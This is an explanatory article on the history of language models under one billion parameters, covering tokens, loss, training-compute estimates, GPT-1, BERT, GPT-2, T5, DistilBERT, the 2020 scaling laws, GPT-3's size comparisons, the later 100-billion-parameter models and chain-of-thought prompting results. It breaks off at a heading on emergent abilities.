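# Language models under one billion parameters: their decline after 2020 and their return

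## What model size means, and what counted as large before 2020

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, and it can write by repeatedly drawing from those estimates. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. No agreed border separates small models from large ones, but one billion total parameters is a convenient cutoff because most of the well-known models of 2018 and 2019 fall below it and few of the famous ones after 2020 do.

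Starting in 2020, the leading laboratories moved to models at least a hundred times larger, and small models lost most of their standing as general-purpose tools. Small models have made a comeback since 2023, as researchers began training them on filtered and machine-written text.

### The basic terms

A model reads text as tokens, which a tokenizer produces by usually leaving common words whole and splitting rarer ones. The tokenizer for Google's BERT, for example, splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less", according to *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the model. WebText, the training set of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, came to 40 GB. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (Thomas, 2025) converts this to about 10 billion tokens, or roughly four bytes per token.

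Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −ln p, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss is the average penalty over text the model has not seen. Papers of the period often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) reports a perplexity of 18.4 for GPT-1, GPT-2's predecessor, on its corpus of books. That is a loss of about 2.9 nats, the same uncertainty as picking at random from about 18 equally likely tokens.

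Loss per token is not a fair way to compare models with different tokenizers, because longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. Bits per byte avoids this problem. It is the loss per token divided by ln 2, which converts nats to bits, and then by the average number of bytes per token. For example, a loss of 3 nats per token at four bytes per token is 1.08 bits per byte.

Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns to predict unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues the training briefly on labelled examples of a particular task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Prompting with examples changes no parameters. To get a translation from GPT-2, its developers gave it several lines of the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign, and took its continuation as the translation.

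Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why this helps. When BERT predicts the missing last word of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", it gives high probability to "day" and "life" and spreads some of the rest over words such as "future", "story" and "world". The student can learn from all of these probabilities, whereas ordinary training text provides only one right answer per position. Synthetic data, a looser relative of distillation, is text that one model generates and another trains on. In May 2019 OpenAI published about 250,000 samples of GPT-2's output for each model and sampling setting, so that researchers could study them. The samples would have been synthetic data if someone had trained a new model on them.

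### What training costs, and which parameters count

A simple estimate links size to the cost of training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a language model takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

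Training a model of 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (1.24 × 10^8) × 10^10, or about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes the researcher Andrej Karpathy's code for such a run. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another inside the attention layers, which is less than a tenth of the total for a model of this shape processing 1,024 tokens at a time.

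A model's parameter count, N, depends on whether it includes embeddings. A model turns each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the table's entries are parameters too. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and a width of 768 numbers per token. By the formula in Kaplan and colleagues, its layers hold 12 × 12 × 768², or 85 million parameters. The table for its 50,257 tokens adds 38.6 million, and a small table for positions adds 0.8 million. The total is 124 million, and embeddings make up nearly a third of it.

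The embedding table grows in proportion to the width, while the layers grow with the square of the width and with depth as well. Embeddings are therefore a small share of a big model's parameters but can be most of a small one's. Gemma 3 270M, which Google released in August 2025, is the extreme case. *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025) lists 170 million embedding parameters and only 100 million in the layers that do the processing. The table holds 63 percent of the parameters because the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. Google chose a large vocabulary because it covers rare and specialised tokens, which helps when developers fine-tune the model for a particular field or language. Counting only the layers, this "270M" model is just slightly bigger than the "124M" GPT-2.

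Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N. With embeddings included, the loss seemed to depend on a model's depth as well as its size, but models of different depths fell on a single line once embeddings were excluded. The choice is less clear for estimating compute. Looking up a row in the embedding table takes almost no computation, but GPT-style models use the same table again at the output to score every token in the vocabulary, which does require arithmetic. For the smallest GPT-2, using the full parameter count in 6ND therefore gives a fair estimate, while excluding embeddings gives 5.1 × 10^18, which is somewhat low.

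### 2018: one pretrained model, many fine-tuned copies

GPT-1 had about 117 million parameters. OpenAI pretrained it for a month on a single machine with 8 GPUs, using BooksCorpus, which contains more than 7,000 unpublished books and takes up about 5 GB. OpenAI estimated the total compute from the GPU-hours and an assumed utilisation of 33 percent. The estimate was 0.96 petaflop-days, or 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about eleven times the compute used in Karpathy's run.

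This model needed a lot of compute by the standards of the day. OpenAI listed compute first among the method's drawbacks, noting that many earlier systems were trained from scratch on one GPU. But pretraining only had to happen once, and anyone could then take the released model, add one new output layer and adjust all the parameters on a few thousand or a few hundred thousand labelled examples. Three passes over the labelled data were enough for most tasks.

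Inputs with several parts had to be reformatted. For entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Radford and colleagues joined the two sentences into one string with a separator between them. For multiple choice, they built a string for each possible answer, ran each one through the model and compared the scores. With so little adaptation, GPT-1 beat the previous best result on 9 of 12 tasks. Without pretraining, the same network's average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

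BERT followed within months in two sizes, 110 million and 340 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues chose the smaller size to match GPT-1 but changed the training task. GPT-1 predicts each token from the ones before it. For BERT, they picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and had the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. They also used more text, 3.3 billion words from BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia. Each model took four days to train, the smaller on 16 of Google's TPU chips and the larger on 64.

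On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests widely used to compare models, GPT-1 averaged 75.1. The smaller BERT model was the same size as GPT-1 but had a better training task and four times the text, and it averaged 79.6, 4.5 points higher. The larger BERT, three times the size, gained another 2.5 points, averaging 82.1. This is only one benchmark, but in 2018 size was one of several ways to improve a model and not obviously the most effective.

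Fine-tuning also gave people a reason to prefer small models, because each task ended up with its own model. Someone who wanted sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and question answering from BERT had to store and run three full sets of parameters. Fine-tuning each copy took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU or a few hours on a GPU. Keeping a dozen of them in service was more expensive, and the cost grew with the size of the model.

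### 2019: GPT-2 and T5

In February 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presented GPT-2 in four sizes, all trained on the same data. The researchers found much of the raw web unintelligible, so they relied on people to filter it. They collected about 8 million documents from pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to and that had earned at least three points of approval there. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), the original training used 32 TPU chips for a week and cost about $43,000 at the prices of the time.

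The parameter counts in the paper were wrong. OpenAI later corrected 117 million to 124 million and 345 million to 355 million, citing an error it did not specify. The printed figures are within about one percent of what the four models would have had with GPT-1's vocabulary of roughly 40,000 tokens, so someone probably calculated the embedding sizes using the old vocabulary. The next table gives the corrected sizes and the share of parameters in the embeddings, calculated from each model's width and depth. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, and enwik8 is a sample of Wikipedia.

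| Printed size | Corrected size | Embedding share | LAMBADA accuracy | Bits per byte on enwik8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 32% | 46.0% | 1.16 |
| 345M | 355M | 15% | 55.5% | 1.01 |
| 762M | 774M | 8% | 60.1% | 0.97 |
| 1,542M | about 1,560M | 5% | 63.2% | 0.93 |

Larger models predicted text better, but the later increases in size helped less. Nearly tripling the size of the smallest model reduced loss by 0.15 bits per byte, and each of the next two doublings reduced it by 0.04. Radford and colleagues reported that all four models still underfit WebText and that their predictions on held-out text were still improving with more training. In 2019, the 124-million-parameter model's developers stopped training it before it had reached its limit.

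OpenAI considered larger models more capable but also easier to misuse. At first it released only the smallest model, citing the risk that people would use the largest to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains the gradual release that followed. OpenAI released the second size in May, judging it easier to misuse than the smallest model but substantially less so than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. It released the full model on 5 November, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported.

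*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion parameters, trained on slices of machines that link 1,024 TPU chips. T5 treats every task as producing output text from input text. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model should produce "Das ist gut."; for a classification task, it should produce the label as a word. The same model and training procedure could therefore be used for every task, although the model still needed fine-tuning.

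Raffel and colleagues' training set, C4, took up about 750 GB, compared with 5 GB for GPT-1 and 40 GB for GPT-2. They built it by filtering a single month of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and removed any page with fewer than five sentences. They also removed any page with a curly bracket, since it probably contained computer code. These rules look crude now, but they show that choosing the text was already part of building a language model.

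### Making BERT smaller

T5 and DistilBERT both appeared in October 2019. Sanh and colleagues developed DistilBERT at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. They were concerned about the environmental impact of training ever-larger models, and about the memory and computing power needed to run them, which kept them off phones.

Their student had the same design as the 110-million-parameter BERT but half the layers, which left it with 66 million parameters. They initialised it by copying every second layer from the teacher. They trained it on BERT's original text with a three-part loss that taught it to match the teacher's probabilities, predict the hidden words, and keep its internal states pointing in the same direction as the teacher's. Training took about 90 hours on 8 GPUs. They compare this with RoBERTa, a retrained and improved BERT, which took a day on 1,024 GPUs.

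| | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110M | 66M |
| Time for one pass over a test set on a CPU | 668 s | 410 s |
| GLUE score | 79.5 | 77.0 |

Sanh and colleagues summarise this as 97 percent of BERT's performance, which is a little generous. Their average includes WNLI, one of the nine GLUE tests, and DistilBERT beats BERT on it. Devlin and colleagues had left WNLI out of their own averages because it was so badly built. Without it, the figure is about 96 percent. The loss is also uneven. DistilBERT trails BERT by 1.4 points on sentiment but by 9.4 points (59.9 against 69.3) on RTE, an entailment test with only about 2,500 examples.

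Removing parts of the training method one at a time showed that most of the small model's quality came from its teacher, BERT. Starting from random parameters instead of the teacher's layers lowered its GLUE score by 3.7 points, and dropping the teacher's probabilities lowered it by 3.0. Dropping the ordinary word-prediction task lowered it by only 0.3. The model is therefore evidence that 66 million parameters can hold most of BERT's skill at these tasks, but not that anyone could have trained such a model as cheaply without BERT to start from.

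Sanh and colleagues cite five other attempts from 2019 to distil BERT or build small versions of it, along with work on pruning redundant parts of a network and storing its parameters at lower precision. They also put a question-answering version of their model, DistilBERT, on an iPhone 7 Plus. It took up 207 MB and ran 71 percent faster than the equivalent BERT model.

### What researchers expected from size

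Most teams building these models expected larger ones to do better. OpenAI wrote that GPT-1 had "significant room for improvement" with more compute and data, and Raffel and colleagues treated it as established that a larger model trained on a larger dataset often does better. The evidence had been less consistent for tasks with little labelled data. Devlin and colleagues mention earlier work in which widening a network from 200 to 600 units helped, but widening it further to 1,000 did not. They therefore presented it as a new finding that "extreme model sizes", meaning 340 million parameters, improved results even on a task with 3,600 training examples.

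GPT-2's developers speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks from the examples that occur naturally in web text, because doing so helps it predict that text. Their results gave this some support. The largest model answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, about five times as many as the smallest.

Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able" in practice, and they did not claim that size would soon change that. Systems that looked up documents did better on factual questions, answering 30 to 50 percent of them. GPT-2's English-to-French translations scored slightly worse than word-by-word substitution from a dictionary, and its news summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. The researchers planned to return to fine-tuning and test GPT-2 on GLUE, but they were unsure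 whether its extra size and data would make up for reading text in only one direction, unlike BERT, which reads in both.

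## 2020: the scaling laws and GPT-3

GPT-2's developers had only four models to compare and could only guess how a much larger one would perform. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a way to calculate this. They trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and BERT, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (not counting embeddings), on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Simple formulas fitted the loss across nearly all of that range. In May, OpenAI followed with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that could do many tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt. Kaplan and colleagues had argued that spending money on larger models would pay off, and GPT-3's results seemed to prove them right.

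### Three power laws

The training text was WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset. A standard run had 250,000 parameter updates, each using about half a million tokens. That makes 131 billion tokens in total, or roughly six passes through the data.

Kaplan and colleagues then studied one limit at a time. To measure the effect of size, they trained models on the full dataset until further training barely helped. To measure the effect of data, they trained a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. For compute, they looked for the best model size at each budget. In all three cases the loss followed a power law, so multiplying the resource by a given factor always multiplied the loss by the same fraction.

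| What limits the model | Fitted loss (nats per token) | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 95% | 84% |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 94% | 80% |
| Compute, C, in petaflop-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 97% | 89% |

These exponents are small. Halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The laws were attractive because they were regular. The trend for size held over six orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending at the largest sizes. Little else about the network seemed to matter. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text also fell in step with loss on WebText2, so the larger models' gains were not limited to one dataset.

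For example, the largest model that OpenAI would train for GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 1,400 times as many as the smallest, which had 125 million. Since 1,400^−0.076 is about 0.58, the law predicts that the largest model's loss will be 58 percent of the smallest's, or 1.60 nats instead of 2.78. This is equivalent to choosing among 5 equally likely tokens instead of 16.

This is a rough estimate. The law counts only non-embedding parameters, and using only those gives a ratio of 0.56. The law also assumes ample data and training to convergence. In addition, 175 billion parameters is more than a hundred times the size of the largest model used to fit it.

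### Where to spend extra compute

A laboratory with a bigger budget can train a larger model, train on more text, or do some of both. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that it should mostly train a larger model:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, the best model has about 5.4 times as many parameters (10^0.73) and trains on about 1.9 times as many tokens (10^0.27). If 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens were best for the old budget, 540 million parameters and 19 billion tokens would be best for the new one, and the loss would be 11 percent lower. With a thousand times the compute, the rule gives 155 times the parameters but only 6.5 times the data.

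The loss falls faster with data than with parameters, so a larger model needs only a little extra data, and the rest of the budget can go to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this rule can look backwards, because the faster improvement from data seems to favor adding data instead.

The advice to stop training early comes from a formula for the loss partway through a run:

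L = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of parameter updates, corrected for the number of tokens in each. The first term is a floor on the loss, set by the model's size. The second is the excess loss that training has not yet removed, which falls to 0.17 nats after 21,000 updates and 0.03 after 210,000. Beyond some point, more updates barely reduce the loss, and the same compute would reduce it more in a larger model, which has a lower floor.

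By this formula, reaching a given loss takes the least compute if training stops while the model's loss is still about 10 percent above the lowest it could reach. Kaplan and colleagues assumed that researchers normally trained to within about 2 percent of that minimum. Their method reached the same loss as the normal practice with 65 percent less compute, using a model 2.7 times as large and 7.7 times fewer updates. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

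These results concern only the compute used for training. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" mentions the compute needed to run the finished model only in an appendix, which says that a smaller model is useful when that compute matters. A model 0.6 times the ideal size needed only about 20 percent more training compute to reach the same loss.

The researchers acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the laws and had not tried higher learning rates (larger parameter changes per update) on short runs. They also noticed that their laws contradict each other if extended far enough, because the lowest loss predicted for a compute budget eventually falls below the lowest loss predicted for the amount of data used. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, though either figure could be off by a factor of ten. They described that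 point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop-days, more than a third of the estimated compute.

In 2022 DeepMind researchers revised the 2020 split between parameters and data, finding that the two should grow at about the same rate. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the difference largely to the earlier work leaving embeddings out of the parameter count in experiments on small models.

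### GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether the trend continued by training eight models with essentially GPT-2's design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens, so the largest took 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest model.

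All eight models also trained on the same mixture of text. Filtered pages from Common Crawl made up 60 percent of it, WebText2 made up 22 percent, and two collections of books and English Wikipedia made up the rest. Brown and colleagues had found that lightly filtered Common Crawl was worse than curated text, so they trained a classifier to pick pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books. The classifier helped cut 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB. They also repeated the sources they trusted more, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl pages.

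GPT-3's design reflects the new advice on compute. Its version with 2.7 billion parameters took about as much compute to train as the larger version of RoBERTa, which has 355 million parameters and is an improved BERT from 2019. OpenAI estimated that RoBERTa was trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as the GPT-3 version.

### Few-shot results by size

GPT-2's developers had tried putting examples of a task in the prompt, with poor results. Brown and colleagues tested the method systematically. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction or question, and a few-shot prompt adds worked examples, usually 10 to 100.

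The table gives few-shot accuracy in percent. LAMBADA is the last-word test also used for GPT-2. In TriviaQA, the model answers factual questions without looking anything up, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most sensible ending to a short description. Answers to the addition problems count only if they are exactly correct.

| Parameters | Training compute (petaflop-days) | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | Two-digit addition |
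|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.6 | 22.0 | 7.0 | 33.5 | 2.0 |
| 350M | 7.4 | 40.4 | 16.3 | 43.1 | 4.1 |
| 760M | 15.8 | 63.2 | 26.5 | 51.3 | 3.5 |
| 1.3B | 27.5 | 57.0 | 32.1 | 54.9 | 4.5 |
| 2.7B | 55.2 | 78.1 | 42.3 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
| 6.7B | 139 | 79.1 | 51.6 | 67.3 | 11.9 |
| 13B | 268 | 81.3 | 57.5 | 71.3 | 55.5 |
| 175B | 3,640 | 86.4 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 100.0 |

Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improve with every increase in model size. Accuracy on addition stays below 12 percent up to 6.7 billion parameters and then jumps to 55.5 percent at 13 billion, an early case of what researchers later called an emergent ability. The choice of sizes exaggerates only the last part of the rise, from 55.5 to 100 percent, because the model grows 13-fold in that step and only about twofold in most of the others. The largest model was probably not just repeating sums from its training data, because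 it got 80 percent of three-digit additions right and a search of the data found only 0.8 percent of those problems.

LAMBADA shows most clearly that small models had trouble working out a task's format from examples. In its few-shot version, each example is a passage with a blank at the end, followed by the missing word, to show that the answer must be exactly one word. These examples raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 76.2 to 86.4 percent but lowered the 125-million-parameter model's from 42.7 to 22.0 percent. Without them, the small model could often guess the word by continuing the passage. The examples also hurt the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and they helped consistently only from 2.7 billion parameters upwards.

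That threshold applies to one task and one set of models. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tested models far smaller than GPT-3 on tasks that require inferring a rule from examples. Cutting the number of examples from ten to one clearly hurt models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters but made little difference to one with 0.13 billion. The two larger models were evidently learning something from the extra examples.

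Larger models also wrote more convincingly. Brown and colleagues asked roughly 80 people per model to tell short machine-written news articles from real ones. Participants were right 76 percent of the time with the smallest model and 52 percent with the largest, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Why people found this convincing

Brown and colleagues extended the trend of loss against training compute by another two orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from it. A laboratory could now estimate the loss from a very expensive training run in advance, which no one could do for a new architecture or training objective.

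Few-shot prompting gave people a reason to want a lower loss, which is not useful in itself. Fine-tuning needed thousands of labelled examples for every new task, and collecting them was often impractical. Brown and colleagues also worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset would pick up accidental patterns in it, so that its test score would overstate its ability at the task. They noted that people can usually do a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of examples.

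Prompting also allowed a single copy of a model to serve every task, including tasks its developers had never considered. Fine-tuning had required a separate copy for each task, which favoured small models. One very large model could now be more practical than dozens of small ones, provided it was good enough without fine-tuning.

On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks, only the largest GPT-3 model beat a fine-tuned BERT. Prompted with 32 examples per task, it averaged 71.8. The larger BERT, with 340 million parameters, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on SuperGLUE's full training set of 125,000 examples. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 averaged only 66.9, on a slightly different set of questions, and the 125-million-parameter version about 50. The pattern was the same on HellaSwag, where a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 75.4 percent, between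 the two largest GPT-3 models. On TriviaQA, prompting overtook fine-tuning at a smaller model size. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 51.6, against 50.1 for a fine-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters.

Few-shot accuracy, averaged over 42 benchmarks, rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy. Brown and colleagues cautioned that this average was not a rigorous measure, but *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) printed a version of their chart. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion among researchers, who found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. Several expected that even larger models would continue to improve. One compared the work to particle accelerator experiments, which need large teams with many kinds of expertise.

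GPT-3 was far from the best system on many tests. A fine-tuned T5 scored 89 on SuperGLUE, 17 points higher than GPT-3. On one of the eight tasks, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance. It was also expensive and awkward to run. Brown and colleagues suggested distilling models like it into smaller ones for specific tasks, since most of a large model's skills are irrelevant to any one job. So far, the benefit of size was mainly that users could do without labelled data and separate fine-tuning, and people valued that enough to overlook the lower scores.

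### What the comparison held fixed

The eight GPT-3 models are a clean test of the effect of size because they have so much in common, but their results depend on those shared conditions. For example, all eight were trained on 300 billion tokens, which gave the smallest model 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest 1.7.

The 2020 scaling laws suggest that the compute used for the 125-million-parameter model would have been better used to train one with roughly 2 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens. Small models were useful as data points, but the theory gave little reason to build one for its own sake. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on too little text by the standards of 2022, so the table probably understates what a model of that size could do. The table also cannot show how much a small model would gain from even more tokens.

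The training text is the more serious limitation. Brown and colleagues knew that quality mattered, since they filtered Common Crawl and repeated Wikipedia, but they gave every model the same mixture. A model with 125 million parameters therefore had to spread its capacity over web pages, novels, encyclopedia articles and, for 7 percent of the words, languages other than English. They did not test whether a small model would do better on text chosen to suit it. The table shows how each size performed on this corpus, but it is easy to misread the scores as the best each size could do.

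*On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) varied the training text of HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart to GPT-3, and found that few-shot performance depended heavily on the source of the text. A larger corpus did not necessarily produce the ability to learn from examples, and some corpora that failed to produce it alone did so in combination. Models with low perplexity were also not always good at learning from examples. The scaling laws predict loss, so this result weakens claims about a model's abilities that are based on them.

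The method of using the models was also fixed, and Schick and Schütze (2020) objected to this within months. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, they compared GPT-3 on SuperGLUE with ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 223 million parameters. Like GPT-3, ALBERT got 32 labelled examples per task, but they trained it on the examples instead of putting them in a prompt.

First they rewrote each task as a sentence with a gap. For example, a yes-or-no question about a passage became the passage, the question and "Answer: ___", with "yes" and "no" among the words that could fill the gap. They fine-tuned several copies of ALBERT on different phrasings and used the copies together to label up to 20,000 examples. Finally, they trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples. The process took a few hours on one GPU.

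This method averaged 74.0, and a version with repeated rounds of labelling averaged 75.4, compared with GPT-3's 71.8. On the development questions, the basic method beat the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 by 18 points. Small models had therefore done poorly on SuperGLUE partly because they were bad at learning from prompts. A small model whose parameters were updated using the same number of labelled examples could match a model nearly 800 times its size.

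Comparing parameter counts somewhat favours ALBERT, because it reuses the same parameters in every layer and so does far more computation than a typical model of its size. Schick and Schütze also had the advantage of unlabelled examples, although they report similar results without them. Their method brought back work that prompting had removed, because someone had to write the phrasings, run the training and maintain a separate model for every task.

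## 2021 and 2022: models near 100 billion parameters and the retreat from small ones

Between August 2021 and November 2022, companies and research groups published papers on at least eight language models with more than 100 billion parameters. Small models still appeared, but mostly as the smaller versions in a series whose largest model got the attention. In 2022, two papers from Google gave researchers reason to think that reasoning and other valuable abilities appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. If that was right, a model with one billion parameters was not worth improving as a general-purpose tool.

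| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Builder | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178B | 300B | AI21 Labs | August 2021 |
| Gopher | 280B | about 300B | DeepMind | December 2021 |
| LaMDA | 137B | – | Google | January 2022 |
| MT-NLG | 530B | – | Microsoft and NVIDIA | January 2022 |
| PaLM | 540B | about 770B | Google | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | 175B | about 300B | Meta | May 2022 |
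| GLM-130B | 130B | 400B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | October 2022 |
| BLOOM | 176B | 366B | BigScience | November 2022 |

The token counts for Gopher and PaLM are estimates from their published training compute, 5.0 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, using C ≈ 6ND. Gopher had 60 percent more parameters than GPT-3 but trained on about the same amount of text, in line with the 2020 advice to use extra compute for larger models. DeepMind abandoned that advice in 2022, when its Chinchilla model outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and similar compute.

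### Why several teams matched GPT-3's size

Five of the eight models have between 130 and 178 billion parameters, and the builders of at least three openly took GPT-3 as their target. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 as an online service but did not release its parameters. Anyone who wanted to compete with it, or study how such a model works, had to build their own.

*Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021) describes two models that AI21 Labs built to compete with GPT-3. They were roughly the same sizes as GPT-3's 6.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions, which made the effect of the design changes easier to see. They used fewer, wider layers and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, which encodes English text in 28 percent fewer tokens than GPT-3's. On ten tasks without examples in the prompt, the large model averaged 66.7 percent, the same as GPT-3, but it was faster. One forum user,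 posting about the release in *New GPT-3 competitor*, had expected any successor to be at least ten times larger than GPT-3.

Meta's researchers wanted a copy of GPT-3 that others could examine. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) followed GPT-3's sizes and settings closely, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable training run. Hardware failures on their cluster of 992 GPUs forced them to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on most tasks. Meta openly released the versions with up to 66 billion parameters and gave researchers the largest on request.

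Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, wanted an open model at least as good as GPT-3 that would run on a single server with eight 40 GB GPUs, or 320 GB in all. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take up 350 GB, so they chose 130 billion, which take up 260 GB. They later compressed the parameters to half a byte each so that the model could run on four consumer GPUs.

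BLOOM came from BigScience, an open collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants. BigScience had a grant of computing time on a French public supercomputer. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the way loss falls with scale to choose the model's size and shape for that amount of computing time.

Models of similar size did not always perform equally well. In comparisons by Zeng and colleagues, BLOOM scored nearly 12 points below GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and 8 points below it on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. GLM-130B scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on both, with 130 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. BLOOM's training text is a likely reason for its low scores in English. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the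 corpus covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and only about 30 percent of it was English.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, compares models from tens of millions to 280 billion parameters on 152 tasks. Making models larger helped most in areas such as reading comprehension and fact-checking. It helped less with logical and mathematical reasoning than with most other skills.

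In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed a way to improve on this by changing only the examples in a few-shot prompt. Suppose an example asks how many tennis balls someone has after starting with 5 and buying 2 cans of 3. The standard version gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. A model that imitates this pattern writes out its working before it answers, so it can use each intermediate result in the next step. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for four of their five mathematics benchmarks.

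The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420M | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| | 2B | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| | 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| | 1.3B | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
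| | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |

With standard prompts, the scores rise slowly with size. Chains of thought lower the small models' scores and double or triple those of the largest models. The small models wrote fluent but illogical working. PaLM's 56.9 percent beat the previous record of 55 percent, held by a GPT-3 system fine-tuned on this kind of problem.

The improvement seems to come from the written reasoning itself. When Wei and colleagues had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA print a row of dots instead of its reasoning, which still gave it extra computation, it scored 6.4 percent, about the same as with a standard prompt. It scored 6.1 percent when the reasoning came after the answer.

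Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only at about 100 billion parameters, but their own results show gains in smaller models, at sizes that varied by task. The method tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion parameters. They tested no PaLM model between 8 and 62 billion, so the improvement could have begun anywhere between those sizes. Easier tasks required fewer parameters; on judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, the method raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 55.1 to 75.2 percent.

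Some of the small models' failures also look like formatting problems. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 fell from 20.6 to 0.9 percent. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, so the model was probably failing to end with a yes or no. Wei and colleagues also only prompted existing models, whereas since 2025 developers have trained some models below one billion parameters to reason step by step.

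### Emergent abilities

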